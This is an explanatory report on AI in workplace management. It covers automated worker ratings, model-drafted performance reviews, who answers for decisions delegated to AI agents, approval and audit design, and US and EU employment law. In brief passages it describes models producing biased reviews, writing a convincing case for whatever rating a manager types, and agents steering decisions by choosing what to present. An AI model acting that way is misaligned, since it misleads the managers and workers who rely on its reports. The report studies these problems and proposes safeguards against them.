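*From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens* describes how short delivery windows lead food delivery riders to take risks on the road, and how pay per delivery encourages them to skip rest. An employer can lengthen the delivery windows and still use the software.

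Bowdler and colleagues found that involving workers in decisions about the system reduced the harm, and that explaining how the system works also helped, but less. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested consultation in a laboratory. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The experiment was small, and nobody had to work under the design afterwards.

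How clear the rules are may matter as much as how strict they are. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 gig workers in India who drove passengers or delivered food and parcels. Workers who reported fair pay, training and other support also reported greater wellbeing, however tightly the software controlled them. The link between support and performance was weakest under moderate control and stronger under loose or strict control. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that moderate control is often confusing, while strict control can work if people understand the rules and can appeal. But their questionnaire measured how strict the control was, not how clear, so it doesn't test that explanation. Workers also rated their own performance, and only once. Given these limits, the survey doesn't justify tightening control.

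### Lower ratings without complaint

Employers don't always hear about it when software rates workers too harshly, as Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe, a task with several steps and more than one good approach. After each of three ten-minute rounds, a manager rated the worker as beginner (earning nothing), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

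The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of manager: a skilled human player, a human player who saw an AI system's recommendation, that AI system alone, or a decision tree. The AI system followed human-defined rules about how quickly a worker should progress towards the pickaxe. The decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, was trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos. Neither the rule-based AI system nor the decision tree was a language model.

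| Who rated the workers | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| The workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, had it counted |

Pay was about 40% lower under the rule-based system than under human managers, and about 60% lower under the decision tree. Workers considered the decision tree less fair than a human manager and were less motivated under it, but Dong and colleagues detected no drop in perceived fairness or motivation under the rule-based system. Workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill when a human manager rated them, and much less when the rule-based system did. Dong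 and colleagues think a low rating from a machine feels less like a personal slight. When a human delivered ratings after seeing the rule-based system's advice, workers again felt unfairly treated if the rating was lower than they expected.

Dong and colleagues call this a risk of "silent exploitation", but the table also allows a milder reading. The rule-based system gave fewer bottom ratings than the human managers did, and it paid less because it put nearly everyone in the middle and almost never gave the top rating. The humans may have been generous, since they rated 46% of attempts as advanced although only 31% of workers had described themselves that way. Nobody established how good each attempt was, so we can't tell from the experiment whose ratings were right.

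The finding on motivation is also less certain than it looks. The estimated change was −0.14 under the decision tree and −0.07 under the rule-based system, but the second estimate had a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05, so motivation could have fallen as much as it did under the decision tree. The participants were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to each other or to their manager, whereas real employees compare their pay. A language model would also explain its ratings in conversation, which might make a low rating feel more personal or more reasonable.

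A company that automates ratings can't assume they are fair just because nobody objects. Before the first pay round, it should have managers and the software rate the same people independently, then compare how many people get each grade and what the total pay would be under each set of ratings.

### Reviews written by a model

Researchers have not yet directly measured what happens to employees when a model writes their reviews. The Microsoft study found that many managers already use models to help with reviews, though those managers still made the judgements themselves. The closest evidence on bias comes from hiring and from other workplace writing.

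*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models respond differently to writing styles more common among women than to those more common among men. The difference appeared across several kinds of task, and the models' tendency to copy the user's style did not fully explain it. In an example about a performance review, one version of the request got a reply in more complex language than the other. Two managers who ask for the same review in different styles may therefore get drafts of different quality without the employee knowing.

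The employee's gender can matter too. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues of reference letters, whose title begins "Kelly is a warm person, Joseph is a role model". In a promotion round, being called a role model probably helps more than being called warm. But the bias doesn't always go the same way. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 22 models on 70 professions in which nearly all favoured women, and also cites research that found the reverse. The direction seems to depend on the task and the wording of the job description, so a company can't fix the problem by adding a few points to one group's scores.

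*BiasLab* (2026) recommends comparing models on workplace questions before choosing one, and presenting each claim in two opposite forms, because models rejected claims more strongly than they endorsed the opposite ones. A company could adapt this for performance reviews by taking 30 old files, swapping the names and pronouns, having the model draft a review from each version, and asking people who don't know about the swap to rate the drafts. If the same work gets a better review under one name, the model is not ready for use.

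Having a manager check the draft is only a partial safeguard. *Contaminated Collaboration* also cites Wilson and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's biased hiring recommendations changed the decisions of the people who received them. A manager should therefore write down a rating, and the two or three incidents that support it, before seeing any draft.

A language model can also write a convincing case for almost any rating. Given the same file, it will cite missed deadlines if the manager types "below expectations" and a grateful customer if the manager types "exceeds expectations". Managers can test a file by asking for both cases. If both are persuasive, the file isn't enough to decide the rating, and the manager needs to talk to people who worked with the employee. The employee should also see the evidence and be able to correct it before the rating becomes final. Where the law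 entitles people to an explanation of a decision, the company needs to give the reasons that led to the rating, which may be missing from a justification that a model wrote afterwards.

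## Who answers for a delegated decision

A manager who signs a performance review that a model drafted is formally responsible for it, even if it turns out to be unfair and the manager had little influence over what it said. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in a Wharton School study found it unclear who should answer for failures as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

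### The right to approve and actual control

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over a decision. Real authority comes from initiative and information, so it tends to pass to whoever prepares the file.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI agents. In its invented example, an agent in a finance department reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and writes a short memo advising the manager to approve, reject or hold the payment. Only the manager can release the money. But a manager who reads only the memos won't learn that a supplier has raised its price unless the agent mentions it. The agent also chooses which options to present, and may never include asking for a discount.

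Workload makes this worse. If a manager has two hours a day for 40 memos, and comparing an invoice with its order takes ten minutes, the manager can check at most 12. The agent's recommendation settles the other 28, even though the manager has the right to reject all 40. The manager regains some control if the manager, not the agent, chooses which 12 to check.

Giving up real authority isn't always a mistake, since managers have always approved work by specialists that they could not have done themselves. People can also steer an agent's recommendation. At Andon Market, the agent recommended a dismissal and people approved it, but one of their colleagues had prompted the recommendation with a leading question. In either case, knowing who signed off doesn't reliably show who made the decision.

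### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the companies behind it.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to the common advice that every agent should have a named human owner. That owner may just be the nearest available person, who approved the system but did not build it, can see only part of how it works and could hardly have stopped it. The article cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions made by an AI system. That sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

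Blaming the machine is no better. In a survey by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. One panellist, Amit Shah, said describing agents this way allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". An agent cannot lose a bonus, a job or a lawsuit, so blaming it leaves nobody to put things right.

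A fair test of responsibility is whether the person could have prevented the failure with the time, information and authority they had. If a finance manager has to approve 40 invoices a day but can check only 12, the manager can answer for those 12, and whoever set that workload should answer for the rest.

### Reviewing the work of an AI "employee"

How a company describes an agent may affect how carefully people check its work. Wiles and three co-authors from BCG's research institute surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance departments. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart.

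About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents, in which the researchers had planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or from a human employee called Alex who reported to them. Afterwards, the managers could ask for a second reviewer, and they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

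On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. Managers in the AI tool group caught about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups averaged within half a percentage point of that.

The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives their results from the paper's preliminary March 2026 draft.

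| Managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues describe the fall in the first row as a 16% drop in error catching, and the rise in the third as a 44% increase in requests for further review. The accuracy score of 0.44 combines the share of errors that managers caught, which was 37%, with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. If the documents contain 100 errors, 63 get past a manager who thinks a tool wrote the documents and 70 get past one who thinks an AI employee did.

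The paper's later version, published in July 2026, has much the same results. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the drop as about 16%, and Heil's *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Who Holds the Hot Potato?* (2026) gives it as 17%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) overstate the finding. Both report that managers caught 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that this was true only of a subgroup.

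The researchers call the pattern a "hot potato" effect because managers pass the document on before anyone can blame them for it. Heil quotes their explanation that a second review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG authors, told Fortune that people were "passing the buck", which makes work for someone else.

A kinder possible explanation is that some managers in the subgroup asked for a second reviewer because they realised they had not checked very well. Under the experiment's rules, managers who asked gained reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. The average manager caught far fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, the share of managers whose choice was right given how many errors they had caught was about 17 percentage points higher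 with the AI employee label.

Extra review could also make up for part of the weaker checking, though the researchers did not observe any second reviews. If a second reviewer caught the same share of the remaining errors as the first, about 51 of the 100 errors would survive with the tool label, where half of the documents get a second reader, and about 55 with the employee label, where 72% do. The gap would shrink from seven errors to between three and four, but 22 more documents in every hundred would need a second reader.

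### How far to trust the subgroup result

Researchers who find no average effect can usually find one in some subgroup if they try enough of them. Heil notes that this split was not the primary one in the researchers' preregistered plan. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public registration, lists three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups: the manager's field, how often they reviewed others' work and how often they used AI. Whether the organisation listed agents on a chart was not among them. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such organisations, that is only about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label.

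The increase in requests for review is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for the drop in errors caught, which is significant at the usual 5% level, and weaker still for the shift in responsibility, which is significant only at the looser 10% level. Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size. None of these splits produced the same pattern, so the chart is less likely to be merely a proxy for one of those differences.

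Even if the effect is real, adding an agent to an organisation chart may not cause it. The companies that had done so were larger and more often in technology or finance. Their managers were more junior on average and more enthusiastic about AI.

A company can act on the result without settling these doubts, because it loses little by calling its agent "the invoice software". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that presenting AI agents as employees did not make managers any keener to adopt them. Krass also describes an organisation with an agent named Kevin, where staff respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. It would be more useful to ask who gave the software its instructions and who checked its output.

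### Designing an approval

Wiles advises, according to HCAMag, that every agent should have a human owner who is responsible for what it does wrong. To avoid creating a moral crumple zone, the company has to give that owner control as well as responsibility. The owner should be able to change the agent's instructions, limit how many cases it sends to each approver, and switch it off without asking permission. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard proposal with a similar principle, which borrows from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves and makes whoever controls the agent liable.

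The owner answers for the system, and an approver answers for each decision. For a formal warning about lateness, the approval could work like this:

1. The approver opens the attendance record and the employee's own explanation. The software hides its recommendation until then.
2. The approver writes down a decision and the reason for it, in a sentence or two.
3. The software shows its recommendation and the evidence for it.
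4. The approver makes the final decision and notes anything that changed.
5. The employee receives the reasons and the name of a different person who hears appeals.

People quickly learn to open a file and click through without reading it. The form can therefore ask for something that only someone who has read the file would know, such as the dates of the late arrivals that count towards the warning.

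Writing the decision first also lets the company measure who has real authority. If an approver's first decisions match the software's recommendations in 85 of 100 cases and the final decisions match in 99, the approver gave way in 14 of the 15 disagreements. The final decisions alone would show only 99% agreement, which could mean that the approver and the software were both right or that nobody was checking.

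Approvers are sometimes right to defer to the system, as they would have been with the Kickstarter forecasts. But if they almost always defer, the system is deciding alone, even if the procedure requires human approval. The company should then either accept that and hold the owner responsible for the results, or give approvers more time and fewer cases.

This procedure might take a quarter of an hour per case, which is reasonable for a decision about someone's pay or job but not for each of 40 invoices. A manager could follow it for a few randomly chosen invoices each day and for every payment above a certain amount. Some laws require human review of certain decisions about workers, so a company has less freedom to cut back on review in those cases.

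Appeals need a person who can reverse the decision and who had no part in making it. Tech Policy Press describes workers on digital platforms who get nowhere when they challenge an algorithm's judgement or ask for help, even though any system can mislabel or misinterpret data. Whoever hears the appeal should start from the evidence and the employee's account, because starting from the system's recommendation would repeat the approver's problem. Successful appeals also reveal faults in the system. If several people show that the software counted approved medical appointments as lateness, the company should correct every affected record, including those of people who didn't appeal.

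### Testing the approvers

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. If one file in 500 contains an error and an approver reads ten a day, they will come across an error about once every ten weeks. Few people will read carefully for that long without finding anything wrong. An approver whose employer rewards speed has even less reason to read carefully, as in the model by Huang and colleagues in which rational workers check too little.

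A company can plant errors in files so that approvers have something to find. If one in every 20 files contains a planted error, the same approver sees one every two days. The company should tell approvers that it plants errors, use invented cases when a decision concerns a person, and remove every planted error before anyone acts on the file.

Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones get through. If an approver catches 14 of 20 planted errors and finds 7 real ones in the same period, the files probably contained about 10 real errors (7 ÷ 0.7), of which 3 got through. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A company can make that more likely by copying mistakes the system has made.

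Small tests are imprecise. A score of 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 48% to 85%, so one bad month is weak evidence about any one person. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 37% of errors from one who catches 30%, the gap in the Wiles experiment, would take about 700 planted errors for each. The method can reveal that approvers as a group are catching almost nothing, but it is a poor way to rank them. If the scores affected pay, approvers would also learn to look for the planted kind of error and neglect the rest.

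### Human evasion and machine logs

A reasonable reply is that managers avoided blame long before AI, by citing head office, a committee or company policy. Heil recalls that the philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody". The Wiles experiment provides some support, because managers shared out the blame whether they thought a human employee or an AI tool had drafted the documents. Those who thought it was an employee took 56% of the responsibility themselves and gave 35% to their team, while those who thought it was an AI tool took 59% and gave 21% to their team. The important difference is that a team can explain itself, learn from the mistake and bear some of the consequences.

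Approvers also lost control of delegated decisions before AI. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* argues that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to people. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses. Leeson also ran the office that recorded the trades, so managers in London relied on reports he controlled. A company can apply the same lesson to AI agents by giving approvers evidence directly from the original records rather than from the agent that made the recommendation.

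A system that logs its work may be easier to audit than a person. An auditor can give the software the same case again with a different name or age and see whether the recommendation changes, but can't rerun a manager's past decision this way. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes studying human oversight through records of how much of a task a person handed over, what they checked afterwards and whether they took back control. Most organisations keep no comparable records of decisions that managers make in conversation.

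This advantage depends on what the company records. A log of an approval typically contains the approver's name and the time of the click, but it can't show whether the approver read anything. It may not include who chose the model, wrote its instructions or set the quota of 40 files a day. An investigator working from that log will find the approver first and may look no further, so a thorough log of approvals can create a moral crumple zone. The company should record choices about the system as it records approvals, with a name, date and reason for each. It should also keep the version of the model and the instructions that produced each decision, because nobody can rerun the case without them.

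## What the law requires of automated management

A company that delegates part of a personnel decision to software may have to prove that a person really took part. Suppose a language model reads a call-centre operator's transcripts and drafts a rating of "below expectations". The manager approves the draft eight seconds after opening it, and a month later the company dismisses the operator because of the rating. The ordinary rules on dismissal and discrimination apply as they would if the manager had written the rating. Newer laws add duties because software was involved, but these vary by place, and legislators moved several of the dates they take effect in 2025 and 2026.

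| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a serious decision made only by software | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | Workers | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for employment | Workers and job applicants | From 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
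| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms such as Uber | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employees and applicants | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employees, applicants and consumers | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California AB 1883 | Employees | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employees | From 1 July 2027 |

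The longest delay is in the AI Act, where amendments published in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate performance, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or decide on promotion and dismissal. Systems that do only preparatory work are exempt unless they profile individuals, so a model that rates operators would count as high-risk.

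### Telling workers and explaining decisions

Illinois employers must tell workers that they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The law took effect without specifying what the notice should contain, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). The state did not propose rules until May 2026. These would require employers to describe how they use the technology and what kinds of data it considers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

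The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires employers to give notice before a decision that involves software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the worker, the employer has 30 days to describe it in plain language, including the software's role. The worker can then ask for the system's name and version and the sources of the data. Workers can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a call-center operator could dispute a call that the software attributed to the wrong person, but not its classification of the operator's tone as impatient.

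California's SB 947 requires a notice only after the employer has made its decision. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must tell them so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must confirm that a person corroborated the result and name a contact. The employee can request a description of their own data that the system used. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier draft would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of that data.

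In the EU, people subject to a solely automated decision can already ask for meaningful information about its logic. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check for a mobile phone contract, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that giving a formula is not enough. A justification that a model writes after the decision may therefore not meet this requirement.

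### What counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but employees can rarely refuse their employer freely enough for consent to be valid. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. The European Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so the wording may have changed.

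A token human approval does not exempt a company from the ban on solely automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges rejected the argument because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Under the ruling, the company has to prove what its reviewers did as well as name them.

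The Ola case shows that the law can also apply to decisions other than dismissal. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in allocating work and fares. In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. By analogy, the operator's rating could be the unlawful decision even if a personnel officer signed the dismissal, though the SCHUFA case was about lending.

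In California, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The law does not define "primarily", so an employer may be tempted to describe every system as a minor factor, which would also avoid the requirement to give notice.

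Two features of the Californian text could cause trouble. First, it accepts managers' evaluations as corroborating evidence, so a company could use an evaluation drafted by the model to corroborate the model's own output. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the law, would have to ask who wrote the evaluation. Second, the employer must prove that it complied once someone shows that it used an automated system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the law's duties concern disciplinary and termination decisions. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier draft, and an employer might argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

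Colorado's definition of human review is the most detailed. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". But the employer must provide this review only if the worker asks for it after an adverse decision, and only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Tools that only summarise or draft for human review are largely exempt. A tool that drafts a proposed rating would probably not be exempt, because the law covers classifications and recommendations that affect the outcome.

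The eight-second approval would therefore fare differently from place to place:

| Law | What an investigator would ask | Effect of the eight-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did the manager have the power to change the rating, and consider the evidence? | Probably a solely automated decision, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Did the company assign oversight to someone with competence, training and authority? | Strong evidence that the oversight existed only on paper |
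| Platform Work Directive, if the operator worked for a platform | Did a person decide to end the contract? | The platform would need evidence of more than a click |
| California SB 947 | Did a person corroborate the rating? | Nobody can check transcripts in eight seconds, so the company may not use the rating |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | If the operator asked for a review, did a trained person go back to the evidence? | Not a breach in itself, but the later review must be genuine |
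| Illinois HB 3773 | Did the company give notice, and did the tool discriminate? | None, since the law does not require human review |

The company could have corrected most of this in the month between the rating and the dismissal. Someone with the power to reverse the rating could have read a sample of the calls, asked the operator about them and recorded the reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model. Without such a record, the software's log of the eight seconds would be the best evidence against the company.

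### Testing for discrimination

In Illinois, an employer breaks the law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. It also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The law doesn't require employers to test for discriminatory effects, but an employer that has never done so won't know whether it complies. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that California's regulations against discrimination by automated systems have been in force since October 2025. Colorado, by contrast, dropped a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments from its 2024 law before they took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion, but not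 for dismissal.

Whether a model appears to discriminate can depend on the test used. Suppose a model rates 500 operators over 40 and 500 younger ones, and gives a poor rating to 60 of the older group and 30 of the younger. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that compares the rates at which groups get the good outcome and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Here the rates are 88% and 94%, a ratio of 94%, so the model passes. Yet older operators are twice as likely to get a poor rating, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. If poor ratings lead to dismissal, comparing the rates of poor ratings is more informative.

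The leading American lawsuit concerns hiring. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and in 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim. Workday argued that the effect of its tools varied by employer. The court rejected this argument and held that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using the system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

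That ruling is a limited victory. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls the standard at this stage low and expects a stricter review once both sides have exchanged evidence. A March 2026 order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint changed little, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026). The case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026), and no court had yet decided whether the software discriminates.

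Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has reduced its enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the federal job-discrimination agency supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop enforcing the law in cases based only on unequal effects.

### Consulting workers' representatives

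From December 2027, the AI Act will require EU employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but not to get their agreement. German employers often need agreement already, because under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the works council elected by employees must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with members from both and a neutral chair decides.

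The company in the example would have had to negotiate with the council before the model read any transcripts. The council could have insisted that the model only draft, that managers see the calls first, or that nobody lose their job over a score. German employers must also consult the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council cannot veto an ordinary dismissal, but it could have heard the operator's side and objected within a week. This procedure involves people who don't work for the manager, whereas the Californian corroborator may be the manager's own assistant.

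Works councils leave gaps too. Employees have to elect one, and many small firms have none. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company did not need its council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. That reasoning would not cover a company-wide assistant that logs every query. California also leaves room for bargaining, since a union contract can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

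The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a right to information and consultation, and Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* lists human oversight and accountability in algorithmic management among its aims. A person must make any decision to suspend or end someone's account. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. As the deadline for this approached, Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described much uncertainty about how countries would do it. Germany was still drafting its law in May 2026 and did not plan to extend it beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

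No EU law yet gives the same rights to workers outside platform work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, and the Commission has considered including the subject in a planned Quality Jobs Act. The Platform Work Directive took five years from its proposal to the deadline for putting it into national law, so even if the Commission made a proposal promptly, the resulting law might not apply to a call centre until the early 2030s.

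### Uses that the law forbids

Some uses are unlawful even with careful human review. In California, an employer may not use an automated system to infer an employee's race, religion or other protected status, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then act against them for it. An employer that used a model to identify likely union organisers and then acted against them would break this rule.

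The EU and California both restrict software that infers workers' emotions. The EU's AI Act bans it except for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance limits the ban to systems that use biometric data such as a voice or face. A model that judges anger from a worker's tone would be illegal, while one that reads only the transcript would probably not be. The California text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) is not limited to biometric data. It prohibits AI surveillance tools from inferring an employee's emotional state, and it defines these tools to include anything that collects communications.

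It is less clear whether a score for empathy is an inference about emotion or about manners. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. An employer can avoid the legal doubt and the unfairness by scoring what the operator did, such as whether they explained the refund or called back.

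### Objections from employers and unions

Employers' main complaint is that these laws cover too much. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) criticises SB 947 for regulating low-risk tools and adding compliance work and legal risk. Governor Gavin Newsom accepted a similar argument in October 2025, when he vetoed the original "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, as too broad. SB 7 would also have required employers to give notice before using an automated management system. Its narrower successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026.

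The time needed for review depends heavily on what counts as discipline, which SB 947 does not define. A firm that dismisses 50 people a year and spends two hours reviewing each case needs 100 hours, which is small compared with the harm of a wrong dismissal. If every automatic warning for lateness also counts, a large employer that issues 5,000 warnings a year and spends 15 minutes reviewing each would need 1,250 hours. It could reduce that by having software record lateness and leaving warnings to managers.

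The complaint about uncertain rules is harder to answer. Illinois employers have had to give workers a notice since January 2026 without knowing exactly what it must contain. Companies that prepared for the AI Act's original date spent money early, and those that prepared for Colorado's 2024 law spent it on rules that never applied. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's change to worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company that keeps the evidence, the approver's reasons and the model version will have most of what any of these laws requires, whenever they take effect.

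Unions object mainly to weak enforcement. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated SB 947 as a first for the country, but legislators had removed workers' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state and public prosecutors, and had narrowed the bill's protection from "workers" to "employees". Legislators also removed the right to sue from the emotion bill, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. In Colorado, only the attorney general can act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The Uber and Ola drivers, by contrast, brought their own cases under the GDPR.

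SB 947's penalty is $500 per violation. If checking a warning properly costs a company $15 of a manager's time, skipping the check saves money unless the state penalises more than 3% of skipped checks. This calculation leaves out reinstatement, which the Labor Commissioner can order, and punitive damages, which a prosecutor can seek. But none of these remedies applies unless an official learns of the case, and an employee whose company denies relying on the software may never receive the notice that would prompt a complaint.

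## Effects on time, output and the number of managers

Reviewing a model's work and recording the review take time, so a company needs to know how much time the tools save before subtracting those tasks. The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing software. Most of the evidence on output comes from programming, where every change to the code leaves a record. There is much less evidence on whether companies need fewer managers.

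### Email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive Copilot. The trial lasted six months at each firm and ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft's software logged how long people spent on email, in video meetings and on documents, so the results don't depend on what people remembered.

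In their November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues report results for the second half of the trial. Among workers with access, the 80% who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. Averaged over everyone offered the tool, the saving was about 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The lower figure is the better estimate for a company that buys a licence for everybody, since some people will never open the tool.

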